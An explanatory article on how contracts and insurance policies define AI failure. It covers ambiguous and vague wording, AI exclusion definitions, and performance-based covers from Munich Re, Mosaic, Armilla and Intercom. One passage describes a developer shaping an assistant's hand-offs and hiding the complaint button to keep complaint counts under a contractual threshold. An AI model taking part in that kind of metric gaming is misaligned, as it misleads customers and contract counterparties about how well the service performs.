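# Defining AI Failure in Contracts: Hallucination, Drift and Misalignment in Insurance, Warranties, Service Levels and Indemnities

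## What a contract needs from a definition of failure

Businesses that build or use artificial intelligence now sign contracts that settle who pays for its mistakes. Some buy insurance. Others get promises from the system's supplier that it will work as described, that it will meet a measured target, or that the supplier will bear the cost if a customer sues. Each contract needs a definition of failure, because payment is due only once someone can show that a particular event, which lawyers call the trigger, took place.

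Triggers are fairly easy to write for fires and burst pipes but harder for a chatbot's fluent, wrong answer. Such an answer leaves no physical damage, the customer may never notice it, and two sensible people may disagree about whether it was wrong.

Suppose a retailer has an AI assistant on its website that handles 100,000 conversations a month, answers questions about refunds, and can issue refunds of up to $500 without staff approval. The retailer is the deployer, the company that puts the system to use. The developer built the underlying model and supplies it to the retailer under contract.

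### Four kinds of promise

An insurance policy is an insurer's promise to pay for specified losses in return for a premium. A liability policy covers claims that others make against the policyholder, while a first-party policy covers the policyholder's own losses. The policyholder has to show that the loss falls within the cover. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from the policy, and an insurer that relies on one has to prove that it applies. McGuireWoods' *Insurance Claims Deserve Better Than an Algorithm's Opinion* (2026) lists this burden on the insurer among the basics of reading a policy. Insurers often add exclusions through an endorsement, a page that changes the standard wording.

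A warranty is a seller's promise to a buyer that a product has a stated quality. To get compensation, the buyer must prove that the product lacked that quality. A performance guarantee is a numerical warranty in which the seller agrees to pay if the system does not reach a stated figure.

Service level agreements (SLAs) are part of contracts for continuing services such as hosting. They set measured targets, and a provider that misses one owes the customer a credit, usually part of the monthly fee. To claim it, the customer generally needs only the monitoring report, not proof of loss, which is why the credits tend to be small.

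An indemnity is a promise to bear another party's loss, usually a loss that results from a third party's claim. The retailer would have to show that the developer agreed to cover that kind of claim.

The same mistake can count as a failure under one of these promises and not under another. Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and over one month the assistant tells 400 customers that they have 90 days and refunds them $120 each on average. The retailer has lost $48,000 and may recover none of it, even though everybody agrees that the assistant was wrong. If the SLA requires 99 per cent of conversations to be free of error, the developer has met it, since 400 errors in 100,000 conversations is 0.4 per cent. Neither the indemnity nor a liability policy covers the loss, because no third party has made a claim. Under a warranty that the assistant will perform "substantially" as documented,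 the parties would have to argue over what "substantially" means.

If the retailer had refused to pay and the customers had sued, the indemnity and the liability policy would both have become relevant. A similar dispute arose in Moffatt v Air Canada, where a tribunal ordered the airline to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

### Provable, and hard to game

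A useful definition of failure settles most cases before they arise, so that the parties can look at what happened and agree, without lawyers, on whether anybody owes anything. This requires the event to be verifiable, meaning that a party can prove to a court or arbitrator, at reasonable cost, that it occurred.

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) quotes the economist Oliver Hart, who explained the difference with one of his own books. Anybody could read the book and judge its quality, but neither Hart nor Oxford University Press could easily have proved whether it met an agreed standard, so his royalties depended on sales instead. Whether the retailer's assistant "understood" a customer is similarly hard to prove, but a log entry can show that it refunded a purchase on day 45, just as sales records show how many copies of a book were sold.

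A party with money at stake can manipulate stand-ins of this sort. If the developer owes a credit whenever more than 1 per cent of conversations end in a complaint, it can stay under the limit by making the complaint button hard to find, or by having the assistant pass difficult customers to staff so that they drop out of the count. The retailer can cheat too, by feeding the assistant a badly written refund policy in a month when it wants a credit. A good trigger is one that neither side can shift much without improving or damaging the service.

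### Vague words and ambiguous words

Unclear wording is either ambiguous or vague, and the two problems need different fixes. An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings. A vague term has one meaning with no exact boundary, so it clearly covers some cases, clearly excludes others, and leaves some uncertain.

The standard classroom example of ambiguity in a contract is *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp*. In 1957 a New York company sold frozen "chicken" to a Swiss buyer, which expected young birds for broiling and frying but received stewing hens. The buyer sued for breach of the warranty that goods match their description. Friendly (1960) opened his judgment with the question "what is chicken?" and found support for both sides in dictionaries and in the trade, whose witnesses contradicted one another.

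Other evidence favored the seller. The contract referred to government grading, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. The buyer had also offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when broilers of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and the seller was unlikely to have meant to sell at a loss. The judge dismissed the case because the buyer had not met its burden of proving the narrower meaning, but he did not declare that "chicken" meant any chicken.

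One of the buyer's witnesses unintentionally showed how easy the ambiguity was to avoid. He testified that "chicken" meant a broiler, but in his own dealings he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one and "fowl" when he wanted an older bird.

AI contracts contain many ambiguous terms, such as a promise that an assistant will be "99 per cent accurate". Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations in a month, gives four answers in each, and gets 2,000 answers wrong, no two of them in the same conversation. Then 99.5 per cent of its answers were right, but only 98 per cent of its conversations were free of error. The developer has kept its promise if accuracy is measured by answer, but broken it if accuracy is measured by conversation. A few extra words saying which measure applies would have removed the ambiguity.

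Vagueness is harder to fix. If the contract covers "material" errors, a wrongful refund of $400 presumably counts and one of 40 cents presumably does not, but a refund of $15 is unclear. A dictionary won't settle it, and asking what the parties meant won't either, since they probably never thought about it. The drafter can replace the word with a number, say $25, but choosing the number takes work, and ten thousand wrongful refunds of $24.99 each would then not count.

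### Paying now or paying later

Scott and Triantis examine whether that work is worth doing. They divide the cost of a contract into front-end costs, for foreseeing problems and negotiating wording, and back-end costs, for litigation. A precise term, or rule, costs more at the front end, while a vague term, or standard, costs more at the back end because a court must decide what the words require as well as whether somebody complied.

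Scott and Triantis use the example of a widget. If the contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, the court only has to choose between competing evidence of its weight. If the contract calls for a widget of "merchantable" quality, the court must first decide how much weight matters and what other qualities matter. Scott and Triantis use the term "proxies" for the facts a court uses to judge performance. A rule fixes the proxy in advance, while a standard leaves the court to choose one, but they treat this difference as one of degree and describe three levels of precision. For the refund assistant, the most precise trigger would be a particular piece of evidence, such as a log entry recording a refund above $500. A specific event, such as a refund outside the written returns policy, is less precise because the parties can still argue about how to prove it. The least precise trigger,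 such as "failure to handle refunds with reasonable care", leaves nearly everything for the court to decide.

Suppose, for illustration, that a precise definition costs $40,000 to negotiate and a dispute under it costs $100,000, while a vague definition costs $5,000 to write and $300,000 to dispute. The precise definition costs $35,000 more at the start and saves $200,000 in a dispute, so it pays for itself only if the chance of a dispute exceeds 17.5 per cent. That is a high probability for a contract between one retailer and one developer, so "reasonable care" may be the sensible choice for them. An insurer that sells the same wording to thousands of customers spreads the drafting cost over all of them, so it has much more reason to be exact.

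Scott and Triantis point out that commercial parties often use terms they cannot readily verify, though economists had tended to argue that they would avoid them. In a database of 24,965 contracts, 17 per cent contained "best efforts" and 53 per cent contained "reasonable". Scott and Triantis add that courts do not need certainty in a civil case. They weigh the evidence that each side chooses to bring and decide which account is more likely, and most disputes settle before that. A court can also find a good proxy with hindsight. In Bloor v. Falstaff, a brewer had promised its best efforts to sell a brand it had bought, and the trial judge compared the brewer's sales with those of two similar firms. The contract did not specify this benchmark, which had the advantage that neither party controlled it.

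Scott and Triantis conclude that rules suit proxies that will stay accurate however events turn out, and standards suit the rest. This is awkward for AI because a figure that measures this year's assistant well may measure next year's badly. That is a reason to use looser wording where people most want a number.

### When the insurer holds the pen

In insurance disputes, American courts generally read unclear policy wording against the insurer, a doctrine called *contra proferentem*. The blog Policyholder Pulse gives the usual reason, which is that insurers write the forms and customers mostly have to accept them. The rule is strongest for exclusions. The law firm Anderson Kill cites decisions from Missouri and Arizona that call for strict reading of ambiguous clauses that reduce cover, and it adds that the point is especially strong where the insurer has left a term undefined. In Colorado,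 according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, an insurer must write the critical parts of a policy plainly and precisely enough for a reasonable lay person to understand the cover.

So a policyholder would probably have won on the kind of ambiguity that lost the Swiss poultry buyer its case. In a recent case, a hacker posed as an account manager at a vendor of a New Mexico health insurer. Simpson Thacher's *Deeming Cyber Policy Ambiguous* (2025) reports that the state's appeal court found the cyber policy ambiguous and therefore ruled for coverage.

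Large policyholders can sometimes benefit from the rule that ambiguous wording is read against the insurer. Jenner & Block's *California Supreme Court* describes a ruling in favour of Yahoo because the disputed words were the insurers' standard language, and choosing among an insurer's standard terms is not drafting. By contrast, the insurance lawyer Zalma reports a decision that refused to apply the rule for a policyholder with a large in-house insurance department and enough bargaining power to shape the agreement.

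An insurer worried about this rule can either define the excluded failure carefully or write an exclusion so broad that it leaves no doubt. The broad exclusion is easier to write, which helps explain why some AI exclusions apply to any "actual or alleged use" of the technology.

### Outputs that vary from run to run

Ordinary software normally does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, so a customer who finds a bug can usually show it to the vendor. Software warranties often limit the vendor's duty to errors the customer can reproduce. Language models typically choose each word by a weighted random draw, so a model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, even if nothing in the system has changed.

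Suppose the assistant misstates the returns window once in every 200 times a customer asks about it. An expert who asks it 100 times has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no error at all, and would need to ask about 600 times to have a 95 per cent chance of catching even one. Yet if 100,000 customers ask, about 500 will get the wrong answer. Whether the assistant works is therefore a question about its error rate rather than a yes-or-no question, and a single bad answer is little evidence of whether that rate is acceptable.

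Ropes & Gray observes that existing professional indemnity wording was not written with AI outputs in mind, and that most technology and general liability wording assumes a human decision-maker. *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, from the insurer Chubb, adds that it may be hard to show why a system reached a decision, or whether slightly different conditions would have produced a different output. That difficulty raises the cost of any claim that depends on proving a defect or a lack of reasonable care.

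### Silent AI and the split since 2025

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. The market uses the term "silent AI" for AI-driven risks that a policy neither includes nor excludes (Wilhelm, 2025, *Silent AI cover*). Ropes & Gray point out that, because of this uncertainty, a business may count on cover that the insurer later disputes, or may never make a claim that it was entitled to make.

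Our retailer would have trouble working out which policy might cover its loss. Cyber policies usually respond to security incidents and data breaches, and a wrong answer about refunds is neither. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain advertising claims. Chubb expects that a loss from hallucinated advice would most likely fall under technology errors and omissions cover, which pays for mistakes in technology services, or under professional indemnity cover. It also expects disputes over whether the mistake counts as a professional service and whether the customer relied on it.

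Insurers had a similar problem with hacking twenty years ago, when they discovered that ordinary property and liability policies were paying for losses that nobody had priced (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). In July 2019, a Lloyd's of London bulletin required policies either to grant cyber cover expressly or to exclude it (Regulation Tomorrow, *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*, 2026). Jonathan Hopkins, a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, told the trade paper Insurance Day that regulators and Lloyd's have put little pressure on insurers over AI. He also said that broad exclusions across all of an insurer's policies would be hard to apply because AI often amplifies risks that insurers already cover.

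Many American insurers have still prepared to exclude it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for the US market, published a set of generative AI exclusions in July 2025. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from zero a year or so earlier, with 2,369 of them in force. The count overstates the change in that an insurer may file an exclusion and never attach it to a policy, but it also leaves out insurers that do not file their forms with the states.

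Insurers behind the exclusions fear one error repeated at scale. A clerk who misreads the refund policy costs the retailer a few hundred dollars, but an AI assistant could in principle make the same mistake in every conversation. If it wrongly issued 100,000 refunds of $500 in a month, the retailer would lose $50 million.

Other insurers name the risk and charge for covering it. CFC (2026), a specialist insurer, said in June that it was adding explicit AI cover to seven of its policies and would address hallucination and model drift, a decline or change in a system's performance over time. Some companies have begun to sell separate AI liability policies. In Insurance Business' *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, a broker says that some insurers in the British cyber market cover AI up to the full policy limit, while one or two stop at around £250,000. Law360's *UK Carriers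 Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* finds that certain British insurers are moving to express cover, while American ones are concentrating on exclusions.

An insurer that excludes AI entirely has to define AI, but has little need to define AI failure. One that covers hallucination or drift does have to define failure, in wording that will hold up if an opposing party challenges it. No leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the exclusions as of July 2026, when Insurance Journal interviewed the insurance litigator Alana McMullin for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

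## Which systems count as artificial intelligence

A clause about AI failure has to define AI. Besides its refund assistant, our retailer might have a formula that sets prices, a spam filter, a spell checker and a program that scores job applicants. Everybody would call the assistant AI. Insurers' definitions differ on the rest, and one arguably excludes even the assistant.

### The word that does the work

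Many definitions are based on one that the 38 countries of the OECD agreed in 2023. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An output can be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content such as text. The system must have an explicit or implicit objective, and its outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A separate sentence adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The EU's AI Act includes both points in the definition itself.

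The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition into seven elements, most of which exclude few systems. Adaptiveness is optional, for example, and a program that waits for a person to type something is autonomous enough if it then produces the output by itself. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers". The Act's preamble contrasts inference with software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission takes inference to include machine learning and older programs that reason from knowledge experts have encoded.

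A spam filter counts as AI under the guidelines because it learns patterns from emails that people have labelled. The guidelines exclude linear and logistic regression methods, even though a linear regression also learns from past data by fitting a simple formula to it. The retailer could use one to estimate how many coats it will sell at each price. The guidelines accept that such models can infer, but say they do not go beyond "basic data processing". They treat many years of established use as a sign of this, although spam filters have also been around for decades. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the examples in the draft for lacking an obvious underlying logic.

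An imprecise definition of AI matters less in the Commission's guidelines than in an insurance policy. The guidelines are not binding, they warn against applying the definition mechanically, and the Act imposes no obligations on most systems that count as AI. In an insurance policy, whether the insurer pays may depend on the same words.

### How insurers changed the wording

In *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, a 2025 article for the trade publication The Insurer, Gale compared American insurers' filings and found no consistent approach to defining AI. W. R. Berkley, which filed one of the broadest exclusions, kept the core of the OECD definition but dropped the sentence about autonomy and adaptiveness. It added that AI includes, "without limitation", systems that generate "derived synthetic content", a phrase close to one in a 2023 White House order.

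Berkley's policyholders have no preamble or guidelines that would exclude a pricing formula from the definition. Gale notes that even a statistical model might qualify, and Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* adds that, read literally, the definition could cover tasks that companies have done with machine assistance for years. The wording has also appeared in London, where Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed a Lloyd's Market Association forum an identical specimen definition in April.

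National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* objects that few of the brokers who sell these policies, the risk managers who buy them, or the claim handlers and judges who apply them could say whether a given program "infers" anything.

Simpler definitions also have problems. Hopkins also listed the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's definition, "a technology that is autonomous", which would arguably cover a thermostat. Guidance for British judges refers to tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", but Gale points out that people revise their view of what requires intelligence as they get used to cleverer machines.

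Cincinnati Financial may have narrowed its exclusion by accident. Its definition opens with technology that allows machines to "mimic human thinking or learning", continues with the OECD's language, and ends "in order to generate derived synthetic content". If that ending limits everything before it, the exclusion covers only generative AI, which produces new content such as text and images. That reading fits poorly with Cincinnati's decision to start from a definition written for all AI and to call the defined term "artificial intelligence". The wording is ambiguous in the way "chicken" was, and because it appears in an exclusion, an American court would probably choose the narrower meaning. The insurer could then have to pay claims over a biased hiring program.

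Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". This is circular, so a court would probably have to look elsewhere for the meaning. Courts normally turn to a dictionary or common usage when a policy leaves a term undefined, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from the Big “I”, an association of American insurance agents. The word "anything" also makes the definition too broad, because a delivery van with an AI route planner would count as AI, and so would the retailer using it.

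In a filing it later withdrew, Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content that an AI tool generates. That wording covers a chatbot's answers but not the chatbot itself. Unlike the other definitions, it covers text that an employee copies from a chatbot, though the parties could dispute how much editing makes the text the employee's own.

Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, wrote the definition that most other filings now resemble. The office's *Exclusion* (2025), one of three forms dated January 2026, defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk said it drew on definitions from government and insurance regulators, but Gale could not find a close match for Verisk's definition.

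"Trained on data" is easier to prove than "infers", since a supplier's documents will usually show whether anybody trained the program. The least clear word is "responses", which the form does not define. A spam filter's verdict could be called a response to an email, but a policyholder would answer that the defined term is "generative" and that every listed example is a kind of content.

The table gives the most natural reading of each definition, but a court could reject that reading. The spelling checker is the older kind that compares each word with a list, and the hiring classifier learned from past hiring decisions how to score applicants.

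| Case | EU AI Act, with guidelines | OECD, Berkley and Lloyd's specimen | Cincinnati | Frederick Mutual | Philadelphia (withdrawn) | Verisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression for pricing | Probably out | In | Disputable | Unclear | Out | Probably out |
| Spam filter | In | In | Disputable | Unclear | Out | Probably out |
| Spelling checker | Out | Disputable | Probably out | Probably out | Out | Out |
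| Hiring classifier | In | In | Disputable | Probably in | Out | Probably out |
| Chatbot | In | In | In | In | Out, but its answers are in | In |
| Chatbot text, copied and edited | Out | Out | Out | Unclear | In, until heavily edited | Out |

The copied text mostly falls outside definitions of AI because text is not a system. An insurer that wanted to exclude losses from it would have to rely on the words that link a loss to AI, such as "arising out of".

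A routine update could change how the spelling checker is classified. If its maker replaces the word list with a language model that also suggests rewrites, the checker becomes generative AI under Verisk's definition, and the retailer may not notice that its insurance has changed.

### Why "generative" leaves out biased classifiers

A classifier picks a label or a score, while a generative model produces something new. Some of the best-known AI harms come from classifiers. In Mobley v. Workday, a California class action, the plaintiffs allege that AI systems produce discriminatory outcomes. Gale observes that exclusions aimed at generative AI might not apply to discrimination by hiring or lending software. Verisk seems to have accepted this limit, since its vice president Joseph Lam told Gale that businesses had used AI for decades and that customers thought generative AI posed unique risks.

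The technical line between generative and other AI is less clear than the word "generative" suggests. The Commission acknowledges that generated content can be described as a sequence of predictions. A company can also build a hiring classifier by giving a language model each application and telling it to reply only "interview" or "reject". Verisk's definition depends on what a system can create, whatever the company uses it for. Two programs could therefore reject the same applicants for the same bad reasons, but the exclusion could apply to only one of them because it can also generate other text.

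Policyholder Pulse describes a different definition, from Hamilton Insurance Group, which refers to systems that produce content in response to user prompts and names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. Google dropped the name Bard in 2024. The definition may also miss a system that drafts emails every night on a schedule, if no user prompts it.

### Too wide in an exclusion, too narrow in a grant of cover

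A wide definition of AI reduces cover when used in an exclusion and increases it when used in a promise to pay. Suppose the retailer's ordinary liability policies all exclude AI as Berkley defines it, and the retailer buys a separate policy that covers only generative AI. Customers then claim $300,000 over the assistant's wrong answers, and rejected applicants claim $600,000 over the hiring classifier. The separate policy may cover the $300,000, but none of the policies covers the $600,000, because the classifier is AI under Berkley's definition but is not generative AI.

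A retailer with Verisk's exclusion would have a smaller gap. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy that the start-up Testudo designed with such exclusions in mind. It covers injury, property damage, defamation and third parties' financial losses caused by generative AI. But Testudo said it would not yet insure businesses that customise an underlying model to create their own application, so a retailer that had built its assistant this way might not qualify.

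An insurer saves money by drafting exclusions too widely and grants of cover too narrowly. Policyholder Pulse notes that courts tend to read exclusions narrowly and grants broadly, and may refuse to apply an exclusion so wide that it removes the cover the customer bought. If a policy uses the same unclear definition in both places, a court could read it narrowly in the exclusion and broadly in the grant.

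How broadly people want AI defined also depends on how the definition will affect them. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of American state insurance regulators, asked for comments on a bulletin about insurers' own use of AI. One commenter asked, in a letter published by the NAIC (2023), that "AI systems" exclude deterministic processes and "models using traditional actuarial techniques". Berkley's exclusion has no such exception that would cover the retailer's pricing formula.

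### Where the system ends

Even a program that is plainly AI has parts that are not AI. The retailer's assistant consists of a language model, a prompt containing standing instructions, a retrieval step that fetches documents for the model to read, and a tool that issues refunds. Staff review refunds above $500. If one part fails, the contract has to specify whether that counts as a failure of "the AI system".

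Suppose the 400 wrongful refunds of $120 in the earlier example had different causes. In 250 cases, the retrieval step fetched a returns page that the retailer had forgotten to update. In 100 cases, the model misread the correct page. In the other 50, the refund tool, which the developer also supplied, miscalculated the purchase date. The developer has warranted that the AI system will not issue refunds outside the returns policy. If "AI system" means only the model, the developer owes $12,000. Including the refund tool raises that to $18,000, and including the retailer's documents as well raises it to $48,000.

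The parties would swap arguments if customers had sued over such errors and the retailer's policy excluded AI. The insurer would argue that everything was part of the AI system, while the retailer would say that the old page was a clerical mistake and the date error an ordinary software bug.

The published definitions give little help. Verisk's refers to a "system or model", so either boundary is open to argument. The Commission includes both hardware and software in the machine. It treats the data the system uses, the instructions for use and the surrounding customer service workflow as separate from the system's internal operation. It also distinguishes a recommendation, which a person evaluates, from a decision, which takes effect automatically. That distinction is less useful for the refunds above $500 if an employee approves 200 of them in ten minutes. A contract could treat an approval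 as human only if the log shows that the reviewer opened the customer's file.

Parties to a warranty or an SLA can avoid much of the problem by naming the product and listing its model version, prompts, document sources and tools. But an exclusion in a standard form has to describe systems the insurer has never seen, including other companies' systems. Big “I” reports that the definitions in recent filings do not distinguish a policyholder's internal AI tools from third-party AI services. The retailer's insurer could therefore argue that an exclusion applies to AI that the courier uses.

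### How far the exclusions have spread

Gale cautioned in 2025 that few policies, if any, yet contained the new exclusions. By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use Verisk's forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). That title overstates the evidence, because it appears to rest on the 2,369 records in force, which count filings in each state, not policies. One insurer filing one form nationwide can produce dozens of records.

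Big “I” also cites figures from Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurance filings, for January to late April 2026. Seven insurers made more than 60 per cent of the generative AI filings. About 40 per cent of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exhausts the policy beneath them. Regulators had approved over 41 per cent of the filings and rejected fewer than 1 per cent. Their reasons included overly broad language and missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI.

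The forms have been approved, but Lam told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, described exclusions as spreading through general liability and professional policies. Large American insurers have the wording ready in nearly every state, but the share of policies that contain it is unknown.

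## Failure as a missed performance figure

Once a contract specifies the system it covers, it can define failure as a single wrong output, an error rate above an agreed figure, or a claim by a third party. The definition often determines who bears the loss, as it did with the retailer's 400 wrongful refunds.

Most guarantees use the error rate, mainly because it is cheaper to insure. Suppose a retailer expects 400 wrong refunds a month at $120 each, and an insurer agrees to repay them all. The insurer would have to charge more than $48,000 a month to pay back $48,000, so the retailer would do better to keep its money. Insurance is more useful against an unusually bad month. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a set of slides from the German reinsurer Munich Re, describes the product as "insuring the risk of errors above expectation".

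Some guarantees do pay for one wrong output. Munich Re's *aiSure™* describes one from Barker, a company that values luxury assets used as loan collateral. Barker pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers what Barker owes. This works because the parties can compare a valuation with another number. In Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank that replaces its property valuers with AI has cover for any mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". Somebody would have to decide what a human valuer would have done, so this trigger is nearly as vague as "reasonable care".

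### aiSure and Mosaic

Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 and now sells the cover as aiSure. In February 2026 the specialist insurer Mosaic began offering a version for companies that sell AI, with a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

The cover is based on a promise the vendor has made to its customer, which might be that its software will catch 98 per cent of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic compares the software's past predictions with actual outcomes to see whether 98 per cent is realistic, and writes the figure into the policy. If the software falls short, the vendor owes its customer compensation and Mosaic reimburses the vendor. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, said in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*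 that the threshold is "not a one-size-fits-all number". His other examples were a valuation model accurate to within 10 per cent of the sale price and a quality-control system that detects 95 per cent of defects.

Mosaic calls this structure "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays a preset amount when a specified event occurs. An earthquake policy of this type might pay $1 million after any tremor above a certain magnitude, regardless of the damage. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, reports that some insurers are trying parametric cover for AI. Mosaic's cover, however, is still based on indemnity, as Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* explains. Missing the threshold triggers the cover, but the payout depends on what the vendor owes.

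That amount depends in turn on whether the contract makes the vendor pay for every miss once the software falls short of the guarantee, or only for the misses beyond the number allowed. Suppose 10,000 fraudulent transactions pass through the software in a quarter and it misses 300 of them, at an average cost of $150 each. The 98 per cent guarantee allows 200 misses, so the vendor owes $15,000 if it must pay only for the excess and $45,000 if it must pay for them all. A contract that covers only the excess has to use an average cost per miss, because nobody can say which 100 of the 300 were the excess ones.

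All of Bertram's examples rely on a fact that becomes known later, such as a sale price. Even then, some failures may never be counted. Suppose a batch has 1,000 defective parts, the AI catches 900, and customers discover only 40 of the remaining 100. The recorded catch rate would then be 900 out of 940, or 95.7 per cent, so the vendor would appear to have kept a 95 per cent promise with a system that caught 90 per cent.

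A chatbot's answers are harder to check, because usually no later event reveals whether they were right. Munich Re's undated white paper *Insuring Generative AI* sets out what the insurer would need before covering such answers. The evaluation should concern a single specified task, and the developer should limit what users can ask about. The parties must define false or harmful output very clearly, agree a metric and a threshold, and test the system on a representative sample of inputs. The policy then pays only if the model has underperformed and damage occurs.

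Munich Re adds a condition for applications built on another company's model, which that company may update with little explanation. If the underlying model gets worse, or Munich Re expects it to, the insurer may raise the fee, change the threshold or pause the cover. This keeps the insurer's risk steady, but the policyholder could lose its cover just as it begins to need it. The policyholder should therefore ask whether a pause also affects errors that have already happened.

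### Armilla's fall from 95 to 85

Armilla, a Toronto company that arranges AI insurance for insurers at Lloyd's, launched a liability policy in spring 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the policy addressed the "mechanical underperformance" of AI, including hallucinations and performance that declines over time.

Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), which reproduces a Financial Times article, describes a policy that pays only if a third party sues and the AI has performed worse than expected. A mistake alone would not be enough. The policy could pay if a chatbot that had given correct information 95 per cent of the time now did so only 85 per cent of the time.

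The policy would have paid nothing for the retailer's 400 wrongful refunds, because no customer sued. Armilla said that Air Canada's loss over its chatbot's invented discount would have been covered if the chatbot was found to have performed worse than expected. The passenger's case did not settle whether it had, because the case concerned only one conversation. The airline would have needed records of many other conversations. If those records had shown the chatbot making mistakes at its usual rate, the airline would have had to pay for this one itself.

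The baseline, the recorded performance against which the insurer compares later results, matters as much as those results. A policyholder has reason to want a high baseline. If it can get Armilla to test the chatbot on easy questions, the chatbot may score 95 per cent in the test and 85 per cent with real customers without having declined. The insurer, which would have to pay, would also decide, at least initially, whether performance had fallen short of expectations.

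An earlier Armilla warranty shows how much of a buyer's loss the exclusions can leave uncovered. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) sets out its terms. The buyer of an AI model pays a premium of 3 to 5 per cent of the model's subscription price, and an assessment costs $10,000 to $20,000. If the model misses the performance and fairness metrics in the assessment, the buyer notifies the vendor, gives it time to fix the problem, and then claims up to the annual cost of the model. For a model costing $200,000 a year, the premium would be $6,000 to $10,000 and the buyer could recover at most $200,000, however much damage the errors had done.

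The warranty does not apply if the buyer's data is incomplete or inaccurate compared with the data in the assessment, or if the vendor changes the model in a way that alters its performance. It also excludes cyberattacks, outages and faults in steps before or after the model that are outside the vendor's agreement. These exclusions cover many of the ordinary reasons a model might get worse. The term sheet says that Armilla is "only warranting the effectiveness and accuracy" of its own verification services, so the buyer is mostly insured against errors in Armilla's assessment.

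Armilla has since widened its liability cover with an "all-risks" policy, announced in January, that covers third parties' losses from "hallucination, inaccuracies, drift, or measurable underperformance" (Armilla, 2026). If "or" has its usual meaning, a hallucination could trigger cover even if measured performance has not fallen. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives examples of cover with and without a metric. In one, a purchasing agent falls below an order-accuracy metric listed in the policy. In another, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy the retailer does not offer, and the description mentions no metric. Armilla warns that cover depends on the wording of the policy issued.

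Marketing material can leave the trigger for payment unclear, even for a single insured model. MKIII, a lending company, has insurance for a model that predicts loan defaults. Armilla (2025) wrote that its warranty pays for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below set thresholds. Munich Re's *Case Study* describes its insurance for the same model as covering losses from "inaccuracies in model predictions" and mentions no threshold. These may be separate policies with different triggers, or different descriptions of similar policies. A lender that relied on either would need to read the contract to find the trigger.

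### Intercom's million dollars

Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, will pay $1 million to a customer in its Success Program if Fin does not reach a resolution rate of 65 per cent. Faughnan says in *What is the Fin Guarantee?* that the programme is open to companies in North America and Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month. Intercom chose 65 per cent because its studies found that human staff resolve about that share.

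The customer does not have to prove any loss, so this is closer to true parametric cover than Mosaic's policy is. It depends on how Intercom defines "resolution". Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom counts a resolution when the person Fin is helping confirms that its last answer was satisfactory, or when that person leaves without asking for more help, which Intercom calls an "assumed resolution".

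A customer who gives up therefore usually counts as resolved. Intercom confirms in its list of common questions that it charges for a frustrated customer who just leaves. It does not charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. It also deducts the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation, although the rule does not mention customers who telephone instead or take their business elsewhere. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered, the conversation counts as abandoned rather than resolved.

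A business can set Fin to collect information before it hands a conversation to staff. According to Sher, if a customer asks for a person but stops replying after Fin requests more details, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved. This contradicts another statement on the same page, that a conversation does not count as resolved if the customer explicitly asks for a human at any point.

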